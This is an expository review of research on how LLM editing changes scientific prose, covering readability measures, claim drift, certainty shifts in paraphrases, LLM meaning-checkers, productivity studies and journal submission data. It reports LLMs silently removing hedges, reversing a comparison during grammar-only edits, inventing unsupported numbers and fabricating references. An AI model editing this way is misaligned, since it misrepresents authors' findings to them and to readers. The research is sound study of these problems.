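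Since ChatGPT's release, abstracts have become harder to read by nearly every readability formula, yet readers usually prefer text that a language model has polished. These findings are compatible because the formulas don't measure much of what makes a text clear.

Suppose a draft about blood tests contains the sentence "It was high after it was stored for a week, so we did not use it." The sentence has 16 words and 17 syllables, so its Flesch score is 101, far easier than plain English. An LLM might change it to "Potassium concentrations were high after one week of storage, so we excluded the stored samples." This version has 15 words and 26 syllables, and its score is 45, which is university level. Nearly every reader would find the second version clearer, because in the original they have to work out what each "it" refers to.

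The LLM's version is better only if the author meant potassium. If the previous sentence mentioned both potassium and sodium, the LLM would have had to guess. A wrong guess would read just as well, and neither the formula nor a referee would detect it.

Clarity also depends on how sentences are built. Hazra and colleagues summarise research that found readers follow a text more easily when the grammatical subject is the person or thing that acts, the verb names the action, and new information comes at the end of the sentence. A text can improve in all these ways while its words get longer. Miletić and Falk come closest to showing both effects in the same texts, because experts found their polished paragraphs clearer even though the words were longer.

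Readers from outside a field may react differently. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists and engineers from other disciplines preferred summaries that an LLM had simplified. The simplification lost some precision, for instance where the LLM replaced "latent variables" or "NP-hard" with a general phrase. Some replacements also sounded awkward, such as "chosen limit" for "arbitrary threshold".

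A text can also seem clearer for bad reasons, either because it contains less, like the trial abstracts without effect sizes, or because it sounds more certain. In *Style over Substance?*, the six LLM referees also scored the same research in confident and in cautious wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the confident version for clarity ten times as often as the cautious one, GLM 4.7 five times and GPT-5.5 about twice, while the other three showed no significant preference. If human referees react the same way, an author who removes a justified "may" will get a better score for clarity.

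Asking readers what a text says would be a better test than asking whether they like it. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment by Freeling and others in which undergraduates understood abstracts better, and felt more confident that they had understood, after the researchers improved the writing without an LLM. None of the tests of LLM editing described here measured comprehension, either among native readers or the non-native readers who make up much of the audience for scientific papers.

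## Experiments on whether editing changes the claims

Since 2025, several teams have compared texts claim by claim before and after LLM editing, and found that LLMs often made claims stronger, weaker or broader than the original. The edited claims may no longer match the data. Comprehension tests would not detect this, because they measure only whether readers understand the edited paper. How many of these changes reach published papers depends on whether authors notice them, and there is very little evidence on that.

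### Six kinds of claim drift

The table shows edits to an invented sentence from a paper on farming: "In the 30 fields we sampled, cover crops were associated with roughly 8 per cent more soil carbon, which may improve yields, as one earlier trial found." The sentence limits its claims because the researchers sampled only 30 fields, did not run an experiment, measured carbon imprecisely and have no yield data of their own. Each edit removes or oversteps one of those limits.

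| Kind of drift | Edited wording | What the authors would need to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge removed | "which improves yields" | Yield data |
| Scope widened | "Cover crops are associated with" | Fields in other soils and climates |
| Correlation turned into cause | "Cover crops raised soil carbon by roughly 8 per cent" | An experiment with comparable fields |
| Precision added | "exactly 8 per cent more soil carbon" | Measurements that rule out 7.9 per cent |
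| Superlative inserted | "the greatest gain in soil carbon, roughly 8 per cent" | A comparison with other farming practices |
| Citation dropped | "which may improve yields", with no mention of the trial | Some other evidence about yields |

An LLM asked for concise prose could make most of these changes at once and produce "Cover crops raise soil carbon by 8 per cent and improve yields." This version has 12 words instead of 27, and many readers would find it clearer. To an editor who doesn't know the data, "roughly" and "in the 30 fields we sampled" look like padding. If an LLM edited all of a paper's prose this way, the tables and figures would still be correct, but the text would be fluent and some of its claims would be unsupported.

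*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of programs that predict a paper's chances of acceptance, defines a faithful edit more strictly. When polishing papers, the researchers allowed only edits that kept the same claims at the same strength and scope, with the same numbers, citations and evidence. Edits could not add a claim of novelty or turn an aim into an achievement, as when "we aimed to reduce" becomes "we reduced". Adding "may" to a well-supported result also breaks the rule, because it weakens the claim.

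*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists other ways LLM rewrites can change content, including dropping method names and numbers and adding procedures or parameters that the original never stated. Some rewrites also remove phrases such as "Here we". This affects more than style, because "here we find that" tells the reader that a statement is one team's result, and without it the statement can look like settled knowledge.

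### Changes of meaning after a request for grammar

The test closest to ordinary language editing used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, then revised after receiving comments from an expert. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of request: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, finish the essay, or expand it.

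They then converted every draft into an embedding and measured how far, and in which direction, each revision moved it. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in many different directions. The LLMs' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that no human essay had occupied. The shifts were largest when the LLMs finished or expanded the essays, but they were also large when the LLMs were asked for minimal or grammar-only edits.

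In one example, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the comparison, so it no longer fits the conclusion. Someone checking only the grammar could easily miss the change, because the new sentence is grammatical and contains nearly the same nouns.

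The embeddings are weaker evidence of changed meaning than this example, since they also reflect style. Even with minimal edits, the LLMs' versions had 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns than the students' drafts, which could change an embedding without changing any argument. The paper shows several changed conclusions but does not report how often they occurred. The expert's comments may have prompted some changes of content, although emotional wording shifted even more when the LLMs did not receive them. An editor also has more room to change the argument in an opinion essay than in a Results section full of numbers.

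The same paper reports a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers assigned 45 of them to write without an LLM and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 had it write a large part of the essay. Their essays were neutral on the question 69 per cent more often than those of the people who wrote alone. They also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result.

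All 100 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. The researchers chose them so that language differences would not affect the results, and they leave open how LLMs affect speakers of other languages. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because participants decided how much to use the LLM. People without strong views on money may have been more willing to let it write for them. For scientific writing, the heavy users' satisfaction may matter more than the neutrality of their essays, because it suggests that people accept text that does not quite express what they think.

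### What happens to hedged findings

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on scientific claims. The team gave five LLMs 397 one-sentence findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science, and asked them either to paraphrase each one or to rewrite it as a *New York Times* report. A sixth LLM, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the certainty of the two versions without knowing which was the original. To check its ratings, the team had 129 people rate 240 pairs of texts. The LLM's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for the typical person, though people often disagreed with one another.

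When paraphrasing findings, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty of 37.5 per cent of them, the lowest share of any LLM tested, and Llama 3.3 changed 64 per cent, the highest. These figures count any difference, including "slightly" more or less certain, so many of the changes must have been small.

Belem and colleagues emphasise that most of the LLMs raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For the scientific findings, that ratio combines paraphrases with newspaper reports, a genre in which journalists tend to make bold statements. In paraphrases alone, an average of 26.7 per cent of findings became more certain, which leaves about 24 per cent that became less certain. Paraphrasing therefore changed the strength of about half the findings, with only a slight tendency towards overclaiming.

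Every LLM except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the findings that were tentatively worded to begin with. Strongly worded findings lost certainty in only 20 to 50 per cent of cases. Tentative findings have more room to become stronger, but that alone would not explain the difference, because the two groups were the same size.

The LLMs' tendency to make claims more certain was also stronger in longer texts. Belem and colleagues had the LLMs summarise, paraphrase or simplify 500 academic abstracts, and matched each claim with its counterpart in the new version. Between 15 and 25 per cent of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has checked the matching method against human ratings as thoroughly as the sentence test. But authors are more likely to give an LLM an abstract than a single finding, so if this result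 holds up, it matters more to them than the sentence result.

Larger models still changed the certainty of many findings. In newspaper rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 56 per cent of findings, compared with 75 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (46 and 44 per cent). Paraphrasing the scientific findings repeatedly made little further difference after the first round. In radiology reports, which contain about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five.

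A radiologist's "possible" can affect a patient's treatment, so medical researchers have closely studied whether LLMs change such wording. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had LLMs rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports and called the loss of uncertain language "hedging collapse". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) describes a better measure than counting hedges, which would miss a "may" that had moved from one diagnosis to another. The measure links each word of uncertainty to the diagnosis it qualifies and records whether the LLM made the diagnosis definite, made it more certain but not definite, or added doubt.

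Nnamdi and colleagues (2026) called this kind of error "epistemic erosion" and distinguished it from hallucination, in which an LLM invents facts. Kaliutau's *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) cites their work as showing that LLM summaries and rewrites can change the certainty expressed in clinical, legal and scientific texts.

### Asking for a more compelling paragraph

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 three carefully hedged paragraphs with the data behind them and asked for versions "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". In half of the runs, the models also had strict rules tying every claim to the supplied evidence. A program then compared each revision with the original and counted it as drifted if it contained a number that was not in the data, more superlatives or promotional words than the original, or fewer hedges.

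| LLM and instructions | Revisions | Superlatives added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no rules | 30 | 54 | 96 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, strict rules | 30 | 0 | 29 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, no rules | 15 | 2 | 55 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, strict rules | 15 | 0 | 11 | 60% |

Without the rules, all 45 revisions drifted. The newer model added almost no superlatives but removed slightly more hedges per paragraph than the older one (3.7 vs. 3.2). Its drift is therefore harder to catch, because an author is more likely to notice an unwanted "state-of-the-art" than a missing "may".

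The 45 out of 45 result should be discounted somewhat. The team wrote the three test paragraphs themselves and ran each one many times, so the revisions were not 45 independent cases. Asking for a "compelling" text also invites stronger wording, and a revision could count as drifted after losing a single hedge, even a redundant one. On the other hand, the program could not detect a widened scope or a correlation turned into a cause. Jha and colleagues were also testing rules from their own writing system, so they had reason to hope for a large contrast, though they report that the rules failed in most cases.

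They also had LLMs draft Results sections from data. Each request included two findings that the data could not support, such as a p-value that nobody had calculated. Without the rules, GPT-4o mini invented a number in all 60 cases and GPT-5.2 in 22 of 30. With the rules, the totals fell to 16 and 0. These data were also made up, but the test shows a risk that authors take when they supply notes and ask for finished prose.

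Published abstracts show a similar loss of hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after LLMs became common. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. This 22.8 per cent drop is about one fewer hedge per twelve 200-word abstracts. Hedging fell at both NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the field's main conferences, so a change in the mix of conferences does not explain the drop.

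The pattern resembles GPT-5.2's edits to the test paragraphs and fits Cong and Zhu's finding that GPT-3.5 removed at least a third of the hedge words from abstracts. But counting hedge words cannot show whether the missing ones marked real uncertainty, and writing fashions in machine learning may have changed for other reasons. The researchers do not extend the result to other fields.

### Broader conclusions in summaries

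An LLM that writes an abstract from a finished paper is summarizing it, and a typical error in summaries is to broaden the conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the source abstracts and articles. They checked whether a summary dropped the group or the quantity (so that "most of the patients we treated improved" becomes "patients improve"), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice, such as "farmers should plant cover crops".

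Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of this broad kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 19 of Claude 2's. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries. The difference in frequency was smaller, because an odds ratio exaggerates it when the outcome is common. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

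Not all of these changes are errors. Scientists often use the present tense for results they consider general. Peters and Chin-Yee took the original text as the standard and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. That standard is reasonable for a summary, and even more so for an abstract published under the author's name.

They tested the LLMs in 2024 and early 2025, and the newer ones mostly did worse than the older ones. The Claude models were the exception and generalised least. But in later tests by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of newspaper rewrites about as often as any other LLM, so using one company's models is not a reliable way to avoid the problem.

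### Do non-native authors miss more of these changes?

An author who compares the edited text with the original can undo any of these changes, but non-native authors may catch fewer of them. Many of the changes are small differences in strength, such as between "suggests" and "shows", and languages differ in how writers express uncertainty. Lingard and colleagues found that even a neutral synonym swap can be hard to judge in a second language. Non-native speakers also read English more slowly, so a careful check takes them longer.

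No experiment appears to have directly tested whether non-native speakers miss more changes to their claims than native speakers do. The essay trial excluded non-native speakers, and the tests by Belem and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Kaliutau didn't involve authors. The difference may be small. An author needs little English to remember that the study covered 30 fields, or to notice that a reference is missing, so knowing the research may help authors catch several kinds of change. Native speakers miss things too. People in the certainty study often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain, and the native speakers who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini were satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them.

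The missing figure, the share of changes that authors notice, affects how many strengthened claims stay in a paper. Suppose a paper makes 20 hedged claims and an LLM strengthens eight of them. An author who notices three-quarters of the changes leaves two in the paper, and one who notices half leaves four. Even if native and non-native authors noticed changes equally often, non-native authors' papers would probably contain more claims altered by editing, because a larger share of those papers are LLM-assisted.

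A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant changes in edited versions of paragraphs by native and non-native authors, then count how many of the changes each group approves.

### Checking the edit with another LLM

An author who isn't confident in English may ask a second LLM whether the edited text still means the same thing. Kaliutau tested this on 80 short passages, each with one planted change to a claim. In one, a mineral's water content by weight was changed from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, only the changed claim is false.

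Four LLMs judged whether an altered passage had the same meaning as the original. Each altered passage contained a planted change in meaning, so the correct answer was always to reject it. In one condition, the planted change was the only difference. In another, an LLM had also reworded the rest of the passage but not the altered sentence. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passages and a checklist for changes in facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how often the judges approved the altered version.

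| Judge | Only the claim altered | Surrounding text reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

When Kaliutau compared the same passages across conditions, rewording the text around an edit raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist then reduced them by 24 to 76 points. No judge approved a bare edit but rejected the same edit inside a reworded passage.

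The general question "does this still mean the same?" was least reliable in these experiments when most of a passage had been reworded. Authors are most likely to ask it in that case, because LLMs usually reword most of a paragraph when they polish it. Reading the judge's explanation may help. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it stood alone, but approved it in the reworded passage and described the shift as "minor" in its explanation.

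The test used only LLM-written passages on general topics, taken from a public competition. The planted changes affected possibility, frequency and precision, but not causes, superlatives or citations. In 20 of the 24 reworded passages that Kaliutau reviewed, something besides the planted change had changed, so the test measures the effect of the whole rewrite. These extra changes should have made the passages easier to reject.

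We also don't know how often the checklist makes a judge reject good edits. A judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on the altered passages. The only harmless change in the test was an added heading, and GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 of these. Authors may soon ignore a second LLM that rejects every paragraph.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The cheapest safeguard is a better instruction, and its effect depends heavily on the wording.

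| Instruction | What researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the meaning, invent nothing and keep the certainty | Paraphrased findings whose certainty changed, average of five LLMs | 51% | 40% |
| The same | Newspaper rewrites whose certainty changed, average of five LLMs | 64% | 42% |
| Strict rules tying claims to the evidence | Polished paragraphs that drifted, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 60% |
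| Avoid inaccuracies | Summaries of medical abstracts with a broad conclusion, ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| The same | The same, DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| The same | The same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy in general made the summaries worse for most of the LLMs that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time. Telling the LLMs to keep the meaning and invent nothing reduced the changes, but they still tended towards greater certainty. Only the explicit instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. About 40 per cent of the findings still changed, and errors that balance out across hundreds of sentences are still errors in each author's paper. In the test by Jha and colleagues, the strict rules stopped the LLMs from adding superlatives but not from dropping hedges while they reworked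 the sentences.

Lowering an LLM's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, does not reliably prevent it from changing claims. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent in the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied. When Belem and colleagues did the same, changes in certainty became more common with every LLM. The two studies used different tasks and LLMs. Ordinary chat windows also seldom let authors change the setting.

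Using an LLM for less of the writing may better preserve the writer's claims. In the essay trial, people who used GPT-4o mini for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no LLM. But they chose to use it that way, so they may have had firmer views to begin with. Once an LLM is editing, it is harder to limit it to small changes, as the requests for grammar-only edits to the student essays showed.

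Another option is to check every edit before accepting it. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, one LLM rewrote paragraphs and a second compared each with the original to check that only the presentation had changed. Rejected paragraphs were restored to the author's wording. An LLM from another company then did the same check without seeing the first verdicts. This should reduce changes to the claims, but only as far as the checkers are reliable, and Kaliutau's results suggest that they need a specific list of things to look for.

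The researchers also recommend that a person make the final comparison between the original and edited text. Kaliutau advises keeping the original wording next to the edited sentence where accuracy matters most. The human editors in the trial by Feld and colleagues left that check to the author. No study of LLM editing has measured how much this check reduces changes in meaning.

Jha and colleagues scored their revisions with a program that listed new numbers, lost hedges and added superlatives, so this part of the comparison needed no human judgement and fluent prose could not bias it. Authors could use a similar program to mark sentences that need a second look, and it could easily list missing references as well. It would still miss most edits that turn a correlation into a causal claim.

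## Submissions and published papers

Authors can undo an LLM's changes before they submit, so the editing experiments can't show how many altered claims are published. Records of real papers cover millions of them and show what authors submitted and how editors and referees judged it. Their weakness is that authors chose whether to use an LLM, and researchers have to infer which ones did.

### Output after the first LLM-assisted paper

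Researchers seem to write more papers once they start using LLMs. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology. The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites, and scored every later abstract by how much it resembled a rewrite. They treated an author as having started to use LLMs in the first month that one of the author's abstracts scored above a threshold.

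They then followed 168,553 authors from January 2022 to mid-2024 and compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar authors who had no flagged abstract. They left out papers in the core AI fields, which were already growing quickly. To see whether the gain depended on language, they used names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker.

| Adopters | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
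|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| East Asian names | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The paper's text gives the gain for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions as 43.0 to 89.3 per cent. But its breakdown gives 43.0 per cent as the arXiv figure for everyone with an East Asian name, and 37.7 per cent for those at Asian institutions. With either figure, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained more than authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, who gained 23.7 to 46.2 per cent.

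This is what we would expect if LLMs save the most time for people who write English slowly. But bioRxiv was the only preprint server where authors with Asian names gained significantly more in Asia than in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Many of those working in English-speaking countries also learned English as a second language, so we can't tell from this comparison whether language explains the gain.

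### Random flags produce a rise too

In their critique of the *Science* paper, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces a rise in output even if LLMs have no effect. Suppose a detector flags a share p of all papers at random. The chance that a month with n papers contains at least one flagged paper is:

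chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 15 per cent, the chance is 15 per cent in a month with one paper and 39 per cent in a month with three, so authors tend to "adopt" LLMs in busy months. The month before adoption has the opposite problem. It can't contain a flagged paper, or the adoption date would have been earlier, and months without flagged papers tend to be quiet ones. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the gain from that quiet month, so an author's ordinary later months look like an improvement. If papers arrive at random, the size of the false gain depends only on p:

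false gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1

With p at 15 per cent, authors would appear to write 18 per cent more papers without any change in their habits.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found a rise of about 43 per cent (converting their results from a logarithmic scale). They then replaced the LLM detector with flags unrelated to LLMs. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave a rise of about 45 per cent, and random flags gave about 35 per cent. When they applied the real detector to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed, it still gave a rise of 12 per cent.

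Kusumegi's team replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, which accepts that the artefact is real but argues that it explains only part of the gain. The team also says that Renault's random flags exaggerate the artefact. Prolific authors are more likely both to use LLMs and to receive a random flag, so the random-flag results include some of any real gain. Even so, when the team set random flags to mark the same share of papers as the detector, the gain measured with the detector was still larger, by about 13 per cent at the usual threshold and 20 per cent at a stricter one.

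They also tried designs that avoid the quiet reference month. In one, they identified adopters from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17.3 per cent at the usual threshold and 25.1 per cent at the stricter one, but this design has no control group, so the increase would include any general rise in submissions. Another design found a gain of about 7 per cent, which is probably too low because the control group included authors who adopted LLMs later. The same methods gave gains close to zero on data from before ChatGPT.

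A gain of 7 to 25 per cent is therefore more plausible than the original 36 to 60 per cent. Neither team claims to have shown that LLMs caused it, and authors may start using an LLM because they have several papers to finish.

The artefact also undermines the comparison between native and non-native authors, which used the same method. The false gain grows with the share of flagged papers, and non-native authors use LLMs more. When Renault and colleagues flagged arXiv papers at random, output appeared to rise by about 17 per cent with 10 per cent of papers flagged, and by about 55 per cent with 30 per cent flagged. A difference in LLM use alone could therefore make one group's gain look much larger than another's. The reply re-estimates only the overall gain, so we don't know how much of the extra gain for authors with Asian names is real.

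### Complex prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good prose still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch formula, inverted so that longer words and sentences score higher. They judged quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex than unassisted ones in all three archives. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among unassisted papers, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The pattern held after the team controlled for field and month, and when they measured complexity by syllables per word or by the use of clauses such as "suggesting that…". They also found it when they looked at promotional language.

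The team then checked the result against referees' scores in about 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews whether or not it accepts a paper. Referees gave complex papers higher scores when the writing was unassisted and lower scores when it was LLM-assisted.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. Their results show that complex prose has become a poor guide to quality, but not that it fooled referees. The study measures quality only by the decisions and scores of editors and referees, who marked down the complex LLM-assisted papers. To find papers whose polish hid weak work, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on referees, such as whether other teams could repeat the results.

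Complexity may also reflect different things in the two groups. LLMs lengthen the words in almost any abstract they polish, so a very complex LLM-assisted abstract may be one that the LLM rewrote entirely. Authors who leave that much to an LLM may be in a hurry or new to the field, and their research may be weaker for the same reasons. That would reverse the pattern even if the prose had no effect on the referees.

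The detector makes this more likely because it misses people who thoroughly revise LLM output, so the papers it catches probably over-represent careless users. It also analyzes only abstracts, so it can't show whether an LLM wrote the Discussion, and it can't identify which co-author used one.

Publication by June 2024 is also a rough measure of quality. A preprint posted in January 2023 had 17 months to pass peer review, while one posted in May 2024 had about a month. Controlling for the month of posting makes the comparison fairer, but publication status still gives little information about the quality of the later papers. Some authors may never have submitted their preprint to a journal, and review in economics and law can take years. The ICLR scores avoid these problems but come from a single conference.

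Complexity was also probably never a sign of good writing. In the editing trial by Feld and colleagues, the editors favoured plain words and economists preferred the edited versions, yet Kusumegi and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that complex prose goes with better research.

The data also end in June 2024, when many researchers still wrote without LLMs. Most biomedical papers now show signs of LLM use, so it would be hard to find enough unassisted ones to compare.

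Even if most of these papers don't mislead referees, an editor who can no longer use the writing as a quick first check has to read more closely or rely on something else. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions. Researchers at little-known universities, who include many non-native English writers, could then lose what they gained from better English because of where they work.

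### Submissions to one journal

Preprint archives rarely show which papers journals rejected or why, but the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, have that information. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the journal since January 2021 and the 10,389 reviews that referees had entered as text. They scored each abstract from 0 to 100 per cent with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The score is only a rough measure of how much of the text shows signs of AI.

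There were 42 per cent more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was already available for a year of the earlier period, so the comparison may understate the rise. The number of submissions with little or no sign of AI fell, and the whole increase came from those with more signs of it.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Readability (standard deviations from average) | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
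|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | +0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a score above 30 per cent were rejected without review much more often than those below it. In the table, the rates are 62 per cent and 43 per cent, a gap of 19 percentage points. The editorial puts the gap at nearly 30 points, which is about right only for papers with scores above 70 per cent.

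The editors describe the change as a decline in quality, mainly because Flesch readability scores fell. That conclusion is too strong, because the Flesch formula is a poor measure of how clear a text is to experts. Heavily AI-written abstracts also used the passive less, included more specific details such as numbers, and contained fewer hedges. These are improvements in style, but the editors note that fewer hedges could also mean overconfidence. Nobody compared the abstracts with the findings, so we can't tell how many of the missing hedges had marked real uncertainty.

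More readable papers were slightly less likely to be rejected without review (2.3 points per standard deviation, after adjusting for AI use and other factors). Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite for preprints written without AI, where complex abstracts did better. Editors in management may prefer plainer prose than referees in other fields do.

The most useful evidence on whether AI harms papers is the editors' comparison of papers by the same author. Those with more AI were not significantly more likely to be rejected, which suggests that much of the gap in the table reflects who uses AI heavily rather than what AI does to a paper. But the comparison includes only authors with several submissions, so it may have missed a moderate effect.

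The journal's data show little sign that AI has helped authors outside the English-speaking countries. The editors compared teams based entirely outside the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa with all other teams. For a paper of average readability with no sign of AI, their model implies that about 60 per cent of submissions from teams entirely outside those countries were rejected without review, compared with 28 per cent from other teams. Language can explain only part of that difference, since topics, methods and theory also vary between countries. Heavy AI use was associated with a rate of rejection without review about 19 percentage points higher in both groups. Among papers that reached referees, it was associated with more rejections only for teams with a member in an English-speaking country.

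These results and the productivity studies can both be right. If an LLM lets an author submit more papers, the author may publish more even though journals accept a smaller share. The people who read the submissions then have more work. *Organization Science* has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60, and some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

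Pressure to publish may also explain part of the rise. The editors compared two groups of 48 business schools that had published about as much in leading journals before a well-known ranking appeared in 2005. The first group published more after the ranking, and the second responded less to it. After ChatGPT was released, schools in the first group submitted about 1.2 more papers each per year than schools in the second, and all of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15 per cent. When the editors excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrank by a third and became less certain. A school's response to the 2005 ranking is an indirect sign of what it pays and promotes people for now.

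Referees use AI too, and more than 30 per cent of recent reviews showed some sign of it. The editors compared reviews of the same paper and reviews by the same person, and found that those showing more AI use gave more attention to theory and less to data. Referees who pay less attention to the data are less likely to notice a claim that goes beyond it. So far, AI-written reviews don't seem to have changed decisions, perhaps because editors ignore them or rely on the other referees.

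Almost all the articles the journal has published have AI scores below 15 per cent, but other journals can publish the papers it rejects. Of 412 rejected manuscripts with scores above 70 per cent, about eight, or 1.9 per cent, had already appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8 per cent of those with the lowest scores. Many of the other high-scoring manuscripts are probably still under review.

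### When odd wording gave papers away

Before LLMs, strange wording sometimes exposed papers that journals should never have published. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to "tortured phrases", bizarre substitutes for standard technical terms. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", "big data" became "colossal information" and "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor". Paraphrasing software probably produced these phrases by swapping words for synonyms so that plagiarism checkers would not recognise copied text. Because specialists don't use such phrases, searching for them turned up thousands of suspect papers. Many probably came from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who need publications.

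An LLM doesn't make this kind of mistake, because it chooses each word to fit the words around it, and "signal to" in an engineering paper is nearly always followed by "noise". It can completely reword a copied paragraph and keep the technical terms correct. Someone could also paste in text full of tortured phrases and have an LLM restore the proper terms. The result would pass a plagiarism check and sound normal to a referee, but the research would still be copied or invented.

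The same ability helps honest authors, because an LLM now corrects the kind of wrong dictionary term that might once have made them look like paper-mill customers. But editors have lost a sign of copying that was easy to search for and rarely wrong. A fall in tortured phrases since 2022 would not show that there is less copying, because people now have better tools for it.

### References that do not exist

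It is still easy to check whether a cited paper exists. When LLMs supply references, they often invent them, with plausible titles, recent dates and sometimes the names of real researchers in the field. Two teams have each searched about 2.5 million papers for invented references.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the first audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they used AI to screen articles added to the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. The team could verify 97.1 million of the articles' 126 million references against databases, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch, a website that tracks problem papers, gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, apparently by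 swapping two digits.) The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

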